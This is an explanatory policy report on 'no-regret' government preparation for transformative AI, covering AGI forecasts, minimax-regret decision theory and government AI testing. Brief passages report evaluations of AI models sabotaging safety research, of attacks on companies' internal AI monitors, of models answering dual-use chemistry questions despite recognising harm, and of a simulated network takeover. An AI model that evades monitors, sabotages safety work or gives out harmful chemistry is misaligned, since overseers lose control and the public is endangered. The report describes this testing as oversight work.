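# "No-regret" preparedness for transformative AI: how governments can track it, rehearse for it and learn by using it

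## What are "no-regret" measures, and who proposes them for AI?

A no-regret measure leaves a government better off than inaction would in every future it considers. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use the phrase for preparations that would be worth having whether very powerful systems arrive in two years, in thirty, or not at all. In *Planning and Preparedness*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ask which such investments societies could benefit from today, "regardless of whether a new risk materializes".

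Three steps recur in the debate: finding out what AI systems and computing power exist, rehearsing crises and writing plans for them, and using AI inside government. Decision theory defines "regret" formally, so it is possible to test whether a given step is "no-regret".

### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes economies, security or government on the scale of the industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern such AI, that the change might take years, whereas the industrial revolution took generations.

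Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, as defined in *The geopolitics of AGI*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so either could come without the other. For example, a system well short of AGI might still disrupt an economy if enough firms used it.

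A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary now. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in large data centres.

### Fast progress, divided forecasts

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, reported in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that in March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about one hour, and that horizons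 had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A year later, the figure was about twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking that number literally. METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

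Model capabilities relevant to AI R&D have since become harder to measure, according to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

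Figures from inside the companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, so they still failed at more than half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites similar data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures.

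METR had inside access to Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders must largely take the estimate on trust.

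Forecasts of AGI differ more than the measurements do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that it could come within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that he had said five to ten years the previous December, and that he admits to using urgent language partly so that governments will take the subject seriously. A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a much later median year, 2050, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts.

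Different definitions explain part of the gap. Lee points out that the panel set a high bar, requiring an AI to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The news site Cybernews used a looser definition in October 2026, when it asked 103 AI researchers about systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The researchers disagreed even with this shared definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

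Recent results favour the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of results and found that nearly everyone, including himself, had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. However, eighteen months is a short period for judging a forecast for 2050.

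The choice of policy depends on this dispute. Oliver Stephenson describes the two cases in a background paper in FAS's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). An official who thinks AGI is imminent may want something like nuclear strategy, which would mean managing rivalry between powers and putting safeguards in place before AGI arrives. One who expects AI to spread as electricity did will look to industry rules and retraining workers. Some measures that are essential in the first case are useless or harmful in the second. This makes it appealing to take steps that an official can defend without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

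### How the phrase entered AI policy

The practice of testing AI policy against several futures is older than the "no-regret" label. For its 2023 AI safety summit, the UK government prepared a set of scenarios running to 2030. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately leaves government action out of the scenarios so that officials can "stress test" their own ideas against each one.

In March 2025, Clark wrote that he had so far argued only for "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He listed independent testing of AI models, closer monitoring of the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at AI companies. The list is broader than the term suggests, because chip factories and power stations are expensive. Anthropic, which needs a lot of chips and electricity, would also gain from them whenever powerful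 AI arrives.

Clark also wrote that the steps on his list would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He named some "regretful actions", which help if powerful AI comes soon but do damage if it does not. Very strict security at AI companies would slow their work and might provoke a backlash. Compulsory testing of models before release would add cost and friction. Dramatic public warnings about misuse could lead people to ignore later ones if nothing happened.

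### The forum in the Capitol

On 18 September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people to the US Capitol and asked what "no-regrets" actions the US government could take to prepare for misuse of advanced AI, its spread to dangerous actors, and systems that escape human control. FAS is a policy organisation that has long worked on nuclear risk, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The participants came from government, national security bodies, universities, industry and civil society, and included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu.

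The participants did not agree on what AGI was or when it would come, and several noted that forecasts had been unreliable for as long as the field had existed. They broadly agreed that this uncertainty was a reason to plan early, because the dangers could emerge quickly once systems became more autonomous. FAS reports considerable scepticism towards a "Manhattan Project" for AI, since private companies do most of the work and do it in many countries. The participants thought a government would therefore do better to build up its own competence than to try to take over development.

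In January 2026 FAS published six policy options drawn from the day and from its own analysis:

- Define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on signposts, which are observable events that show a threshold is near. Examples of thresholds are the automation of research and the ability to work alone for long periods.
- Build the government's own capacity to test models, and set safety standards for high-risk uses in national security.
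- Draw up contingency plans and run regular wargames on misuse, loss of control and military escalation.
- Open trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents without fear of an unclear or punitive response.
- Create a hub for the whole government, modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center, to join intelligence with planning and policy analysis.
- Coordinate more closely with allies, above all those that matter to the supply of AI hardware.

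It is hard to judge how much the forum's participants agreed on the list. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not who said it, and FAS states that participants do not necessarily endorse any of the options. They also may not be representative, since they were willing to spend a day on AGI, and FAS notes that others think the idea is too vague or too distant to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Within the list, FAS calls only planning and wargaming "no-regrets", but its conclusion also applies the term to clearer definitions, channels to developers and coordination between agencies.

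### A family of similar ideas

Two months after the forum, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached much the same conclusion from a different concern. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) starts from the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and asks how the government can manage AI risks without stifling the industry. It proposes that the government build the capacity to detect and understand new AI capabilities and risks (situational awareness), change the rules quickly as threats change (agile policymaking), and contain the damage when something goes wrong (incident response).

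For situational awareness, CNAS recommends funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, as the centre of technical expertise, and having Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies. For agility, it recommends preparing plans for particular risk scenarios. For incident response, it calls for regular exercises that include the companies and a review after every real incident.

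Governments can reduce the risk of regretting a measure by preparing it without yet imposing it. Clark lists compulsory testing among the steps a government might regret, while CNAS asks officials to prepare a plan for it in case voluntary arrangements fail. Winter and Bullock make this a general strategy in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. *How major governments can help with the most important century*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports such caution by arguing that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules and processes that no longer make sense, so a commitment made too early may last too long.

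Other writers call measures "robust" or "low-regret", and the two terms mean different things. A robust measure performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is expensive. CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies this standard to twenty options for Europe, which it considers against five futures, ranging from a plateau in progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. A low-regret measure may be wasted in some futures but costs little when it is. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. Two analysts at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed the letter and then, with several co-authors, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). The full IFP report stretches the term by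 including joint guidelines with China on rapid growth in AI capabilities, which may be wise but, unlike a testing laboratory, depend on another government's consent.

### Tracking, rehearsing, adopting

The first of the three measures is tracking. A government laboratory might test whether a new model can break into computer networks before the model is released, then report the result to the responsible ministers. The second is rehearsing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members facing an invented AI emergency. The third is adopting, which means using AI regularly and not only in demonstrations, as when a tax office lets its staff draft replies to the public with an AI system and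 checks the results.

Several proposals include tracking AI and rehearsing for it. Three of the six FAS options concern knowledge of what AI can do and what has gone wrong, and a fourth is planning and wargaming. CNAS lists situational awareness and incident response. RAND's researchers stress that the tools and plans needed in a crisis must exist long before it. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AGI soon, names situational awareness as one of two core priorities for the United States.

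Governments are usually urged to promote AI adoption for productivity and competition rather than preparedness. Adoption is not among the six FAS options, although Stephenson's background paper mentions government adoption under investment in a wider list of policies. CNAS says that much of the policy debate already centres on innovation and faster adoption, and deliberately writes about risk instead. China's "AI Plus" strategy aims for 90% adoption across the economy by 2030, and speakers at the Capitol forum thought that advantage might go to the country that uses AI most widely, whoever builds the best model. One can also defend adoption as preparation, on the grounds that officials who work with these systems learn what they can do. But FAS warns that promoting adoption may also increase exposure to misuse and loss of control.

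## How can a measure be tested for regret?

In decision theory, the regret of an action is the gap between its result and the best result any available action would have produced in the same future. A town that builds no flood defences has no regret after a dry decade. After a decade of floods, its regret is the damage it suffered, minus what it would have spent on the best available defences and still lost to flooding with them in place.

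Planners cannot know their regret when they choose an action, because they don't know which future is coming. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951 as a way round this. The regret of action a in future s is R(a, s) = C(a, s) − C*(s), where C(a, s) is the action's cost in that future and C*(s) is the lowest cost that any action achieves there. Under Savage's rule, a planner works out each action's largest regret across all the futures under consideration, then picks the action for which that largest regret is smallest.

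The rule needs no probabilities, which helps when experts cannot agree on any. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, add that a clear procedure is especially useful to governments, because public decisions can determine whether individual firms succeed or fail, and the procedure protects officials from suspicion of favouritism. Planners call the rule "least worst regret", and researchers have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities.

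### A worked example

Suppose a government faces two possible futures, one with slow AI progress and one with fast progress. It can do nothing, prepare cheaply, or make a heavy commitment, such as a strict licensing system with a large agency to run it. The costs below are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
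|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare cheaply | 1 | 31 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Commit heavily | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If progress is slow, doing nothing is best and costs 0, so the regret of each action equals its cost. If progress is fast, the heavy commitment is best and costs 20, so the regret of each action is its cost minus 20. The largest regrets for the three actions are 80, 11 and 20. A government that follows Savage's rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, so it prepares cheaply, with a largest regret of 11.

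A government that only wanted to minimize its largest possible cost would commit heavily, because that would cost at most 20, while the other two actions could cost 31 or 100. It would then pay 20 even if progress turned out to be slow. Anderson and Zachary point out a more general weakness. If one future is disastrous whatever the government does, that future determines the decision, even when the choice makes almost no difference there. They compared the two rules on random problems of the same size as this one, with two futures, three actions and costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the largest cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the largest regret led to 0.329, which is only about 4% lower.

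An official willing to assign a probability p to fast progress can also compare average costs. Doing nothing costs 100p on average, and preparing costs (1 − p) + 31p, or 1 + 30p. Preparing is cheaper than doing nothing once p exceeds 1/70, or about 1.4%. The heavy commitment costs 20 whatever happens, so it becomes cheaper than preparing once p exceeds 19/30, or about 63%.

Officials whose estimates lie anywhere between 1.4% and 63% can therefore agree to prepare, even if they disagree about when powerful AI will come. But someone who is nearly sure of fast progress should want the heavy commitment at once and may see cheap preparation as a distraction. The width of the range depends entirely on the invented costs.

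### No-regret, low-regret and robust measures

Cheap preparation fails the strict no-regret test in this table because, if progress is slow, it leaves the government worse off by 1 than if it had done nothing. The wasted money is a small loss, so the measure is low-regret.

Suppose preparation also brings an everyday benefit worth 2 in either future. For example, the staff the government hires to test frontier models might also find faults in the ordinary software it buys. Preparation now costs −1 (a small gain) if progress is slow and 29 if it is fast, while inaction still costs 0 and 100. Preparation beats inaction in both futures, so it passes the strict test whatever the chance of fast progress. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle: if you would take an action knowing that an event will happen, and would also take it knowing that the event won't, you should take it without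 knowing which. He thought few real decisions could be settled this easily.

Even with the everyday benefit, preparation has some regret as decision theorists define it. If progress is fast, preparation costs 29 and the heavy commitment costs 20, so a government that only prepared has a regret of 9. Policymakers can still call preparation "no-regret" because they compare it with doing nothing, while decision theorists compare it with the best action available.

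The heavy commitment is robust if the government can bear a cost of 20, because its result is the same in both futures. However, it is neither cheap nor no-regret. To show that a measure is no-regret, its supporters have to name what benefit it brings if no transformative AI arrives, and show that this benefit exceeds the cost. Many lists of "no-regret" measures for AI do not include this comparison with cost.

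### Where the test can mislead

Anderson and Zachary show that adding an option which nobody chooses can change the result of a minimax-regret comparison. Suppose the example, with its original costs, also included a crash programme that costs 60 if progress is slow and 5 if it is fast. The lowest cost in the fast future is now 5, so the largest regret from preparing rises from 11 to 26. The largest regret from the heavy commitment stays at 20, and the crash programme's is 60. Minimax regret now favours the heavy commitment over preparing, although the only change is the addition of a programme the government does not want. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. An advocate in a policy debate could do the same by proposing an extreme option.

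The result also depends on which scenarios the planner lists. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has n quantities to set, such as programme budgets, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. With two budgets, that means at most three scenarios, however many the planner has written. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

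The strict no-regret test is especially sensitive to which futures are on the list. A measure fails if it does more harm than good in even one of them, but it can pass if the planner leaves that future out. Someone who wants to call a measure "no-regret" therefore has an incentive to omit futures in which it does more harm than good.

Anderson and Zachary also assume that the decision does not affect the futures, though they acknowledge that some decisions are self-reinforcing. If a government pays for large new data centres because it expects fast AI progress, it may make that progress faster.

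### What climate planners worked out first

People who plan for climate change have dealt with these problems for longer. They design buildings, drains and sea walls that will last for decades, while climate models disagree about the conditions those structures will face. Stéphane Hallegatte, a climate economist, argued in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) that planners should stop designing for the climate that a model projects and look for designs that cope with a wide range of climates. He examined five methods:

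- No-regret strategies bring benefits even if the climate does not change. Stricter building standards, for example, reduce the damage from today's storms.
- Reversible and flexible options leave room to change course. A city can relax a ban on building in a flood plain, but it cannot easily remove a suburb from one.
- Safety margins are extra capacity bought while it is cheap, such as wider drains in a street that workers are already digging up.
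- "Soft" strategies rely on institutions, finance and long-term planning instead of concrete.
- Shorter decision horizons mean building things that will not last as long, so that the owner can replace them when more is known.

No-regret strategies are only one of the five methods. A planner who accepted nothing else would refuse a safety margin, because wider drains are wasted if heavier rain never comes. A government that accepted only no-regret measures for AI would also rule out safety margins. Many measures that people propose as no-regret fit the other methods better. A crisis plan is a soft measure, which officials can rewrite in a few weeks. A voluntary testing agreement with AI companies is reversible, and a reserve of trained staff is a safety margin.

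Climate economists have also used Savage's rule on a large scale. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) paired each of six climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to make 42 combinations. A discount rate sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, and economists disagree about the right rate partly because the choice is an ethical one. For each combination, they found the emissions-cutting policy that would be best if that combination were correct. They then added a policy of no cuts and computed the regret of all 43 policies under every combination.

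The policy with the smallest maximum regret was designed for a low discount rate of 2%. For most of the cost and damage figures the economists tried, it kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–1910 level. Minimising regret can therefore mean taking substantial action.

The exercise assumes that one of the six models is right. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that this assumption is unjustified, because climate scientists have studied many other models with different forecasts. The problem is worse for AI. Climate economists can at least calculate temperatures and damages from equations, however uncertain. Nobody has a comparable model of the harm AI would do to a country that had failed to prepare, so any regret table for AI policy is based on guesses.

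Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, depends less on such figures. Analysts test a proposed plan against a large number of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues) recommends methods of this kind because they let decision makers see how much robustness costs and how easily each option could change later. It reports that a growing number of case studies show the methods working in practice, and that they need not cost more than traditional ones. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues) is more cautious about any single method. Drawing on interviews with decision makers, most of them leaders of World Bank projects, it concludes that the right method depends on how long a project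 will last, what it costs and how vulnerable it is.

### The value of keeping options open

In a regret table, the government chooses only once, but real governments can learn and choose again, and some early choices make later ones easier. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The worked example contains an option of this kind. In its original form, preparation costs 1 in either future and, if progress is fast, reduces the remaining loss from 100 to 30. The government pays 1 for the chance to save 70, so preparation is worth the money once the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 in 70.

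Winter and Bullock base their whole strategy on option value. "Radical optionality", as they call it, rests on four assumptions in the published essay:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- People are deeply uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will cause, and how best to govern them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
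- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Winter and Bullock later removed it, but they still rely on a milder version. They reject a strict precautionary approach partly because new technologies have usually done more good than harm. A reader who does not share this view will give less weight to the downsides of regulating too early.

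They argue for building capacity before regulating because the two steps go wrong in different ways. Rules written too early often fit poorly and are hard to remove. The US Congress passed a law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the state would have needed another law to correct the figure. With capacity, the risk is starting too late. A government can do without it for a long time, but when the need suddenly arises, nobody can recruit experts and set up secure testing in a few weeks.

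Winter and Bullock mostly recommend ways to gather information and recruit experts. They call for reports from companies on their most advanced models, protection for employees who report dangers, government testing of models, and more expert staff than today's rules require. They describe the burden of one abandoned US reporting rule as about five companies each sending an email every few months.

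Keeping options open also means opposing laws that would close them. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have reversed the moratorium or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

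Radical optionality is "radical" in how much its proponents would spend. They think governments should be ready to put an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital into such measures, even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. They also accept that most of the measures would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. Radical optionality therefore fails the strict test for a no-regret strategy, because it is a bet that a small chance of affecting an enormous outcome is worth a large and probable waste.

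If a small improvement in the odds justifies almost any downside, it might also justify the strict licensing that Winter and Bullock oppose. They avoid this conclusion by treating harm to innovation as the only downside that really matters. Someone who thought this harm was small could accept their arithmetic and call for licensing today.

They answer several objections themselves, including the worry that a government will use a new capability when it doesn't need to. In the example, suppose that a prepared government has a 10% chance of making the heavy commitment needlessly when progress is slow. Preparation then costs an average of 3 in the slow future instead of 1, and it beats inaction only if the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 in 24, rather than 1 in 70. Even after subtracting the everyday benefit of 2, preparation costs 1 on average if progress is slow, so it is no longer no-regret.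 It loses that status once the chance of needless action rises above 5%.

Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to keep regulators in check, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. These choices reduce the risk of abuse but do not remove it, and Bullock (2026) says in a shorter article on the idea that he cannot promise nobody will misuse the new powers.

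A reader of that article raised the opposite problem, that it will be hard to decide when to use the option. An option that a government never uses is worth nothing. If a prepared government has only a 1 in 10 chance of acting in time, the expected saving in the fast future falls from 70 to 7, and preparation is worthwhile only when the chance of fast progress exceeds 1 in 7. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. But someone still has to choose the event in advance and recognise it when it happens.

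### Testing real policies against five futures

CFG has made one of the most systematic attempts to apply this kind of thinking to AI policy. Its researchers began with more than forty policies for Europe, drawn mainly from their earlier work on the geopolitics of AGI and on possible AI futures. They assessed these against their five futures, which run from Plateau to Takeoff. The three in between are Big AI, in which a few companies control the most capable systems; Arms Race, in which AI becomes a main front in the rivalry between the United States and China; and Diplomacy, in which a serious incident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to cooperate.

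Seven CFG staff members assessed each policy independently. They scored its urgency, its political tractability (how far current politics would allow it) and the difficulty of carrying it out, each from 1 to 3. They also judged how the policy would perform in each of the five futures, noting where it would be especially valuable and where it might backfire. Finally, each assessor stated their overall confidence in each policy and chose their own top ten policies.

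CFG kept the twenty policies that performed well across the futures, with extra weight for those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven assessors saw serious downsides in particular futures, or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. CFG advised readers to look more closely at the futures in which a flagged policy might do harm, but did not disqualify the policy. A policy could therefore make the final list without being no-regret, because nearly half of the assessors could have thought it might go badly wrong in some future.

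The surviving measures include some of the hardest reforms in European politics. One is a single EU capital market, which would require member states to harmonise their insolvency laws and financial supervision so that AI companies could raise money across the EU. CFG rates it very urgent but gives it the lowest score for political tractability and the highest for difficulty. Plans to protect national tax revenue if AI replaces large numbers of workers receive the same scores for tractability and difficulty. Another surviving measure is a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed research institution with enough compute to train frontier models. CFG describes its scale as "non-negotiable" and says that smaller efforts have repeatedly failed.

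None of these policies is cheap, and CFG does not claim that they are. Its test shows that a policy would be useful in every future, but not that it would be worth its price, because the assessors did not estimate what each policy would cost in each future or compare the result with doing nothing. In Plateau, for example, CFG expects the CERN for AI to remain valuable for its research and to have "limited downside", but a government that had paid for its computers might not consider the downside limited.

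Hiring AI experts into government comes closer to a no-regret measure. CFG considers it useful even in Plateau, where officials would still have to manage ordinary uses of AI. To show what can happen without such experts, CFG cites a study of AI and public values that the Dutch government commissioned. The study took the government's advisers three and a half years. Their 500-page report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. But CFG gives hiring its highest score for difficulty, because governments would have to pay close to industry salaries and bypass their usual recruitment procedures.

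The assessments are opinions, and CFG calls its scores "indicative rather than precise". The assessors all worked for the organisation that wrote the five futures and helped write the main source of the policies, so they may have shared its blind spots. AI keeps improving and spreading even in the Plateau future. None of the futures includes a collapse in demand for AI that leaves data centres idle, which is when Europe would most regret having built them.

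CFG's ratings of urgency are also inconsistent. Its summary and conclusion each name six "very urgent" policies. The summary's list includes hiring experts and researching how to make models harder to misuse, which the conclusion replaces with simpler digital regulation and a stronger European position in semiconductors.

A larger problem is that the assessors scored each policy separately, but CFG tells governments not to pick individual policies from the list. CFG says the policies work as a system, so leaving some out weakens the rest, and it acknowledges that its method does not capture how they depend on one another. If CFG is right, a government can count on the benefits only if it pays for most of the twenty policies together, including the reforms that CFG considers least likely to succeed.

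## How can a government know what AI systems can do and when they go wrong?

Tracking AI consists of several jobs that depend on one another. A developer tests its new model and tells officials some of what it found. A government laboratory runs its own tests. Companies, and sometimes their employees, report accidents, while intelligence services watch developers abroad. Analysts then have to turn all this into a few pages that a minister can act on. The US government starts at a disadvantage because, as CNAS notes, a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI.

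### Developers test first

A developer usually tests a new model on benchmarks, which are standardised tests with scored answers. It also asks specialists to try to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming, and then publishes some of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this can leave the developer as the main assessor of its own model.

The resulting bias can run in either direction. A company in a hurry to sell may play down a danger, or it may exaggerate one, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its power. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview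 on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its release. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find to establish who was right. Officials deciding whether to warn banks and hospitals need an answer sooner, based on evidence that the company did not select.

### What the government testers do

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It also studies whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether they would sabotage safety research, and how easily a user can break their safeguards.

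UK AISI has far more access to companies' AI systems than a paying customer gets. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It later examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it described how its staff had attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards so that testers can measure its full capabilities. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so its access depends on the companies' continued agreement.

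The American counterpart is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

CAISI also works with private firms. In October 2026, it and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, released a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model got about 67% right. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps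 the questions private because models end up being trained on widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores.

The administration hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre still had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News.

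A second American route runs through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of models before their release:

1. National security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
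3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", chiefly firms that run critical infrastructure.

The White House completed the testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

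The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

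### One evaluation in detail

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 illustrates what such a laboratory can tell a government. The first part used 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A typical task asks a model to find a flaw in a program, break a code or attack a website. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert tasks:

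| Model | Expert tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The second part tested whether a model could combine many steps into one attack. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an intruder has to complete 32 steps to take full control. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had done this before.

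These results helped clarify the dispute over Anthropic's claims. An independent laboratory had found Mythos Preview well ahead of older models, so Anthropic had not made up the advance, but a competitor matched it within weeks. The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the top two models is too small to show which is better at hacking.

The figure from the simulation is much less precise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A minister can conclude from this that a complete attack is possible, but not how often one would work. Real networks may also have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. UK AISI was still building tests with active defences when later models caught up with its existing tests.

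### What the law makes companies report

Tests before release cannot reveal everything that will happen afterwards, so some governments also require developers to report accidents. The main reporting rules differ in what counts as an accident and how soon developers must report it.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duty in force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
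| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All three laws identify the models they cover largely by the computing power used in training.

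In Europe, the precise deadlines come from a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies that have not signed must still report without "undue delay", but they can argue about what that means.

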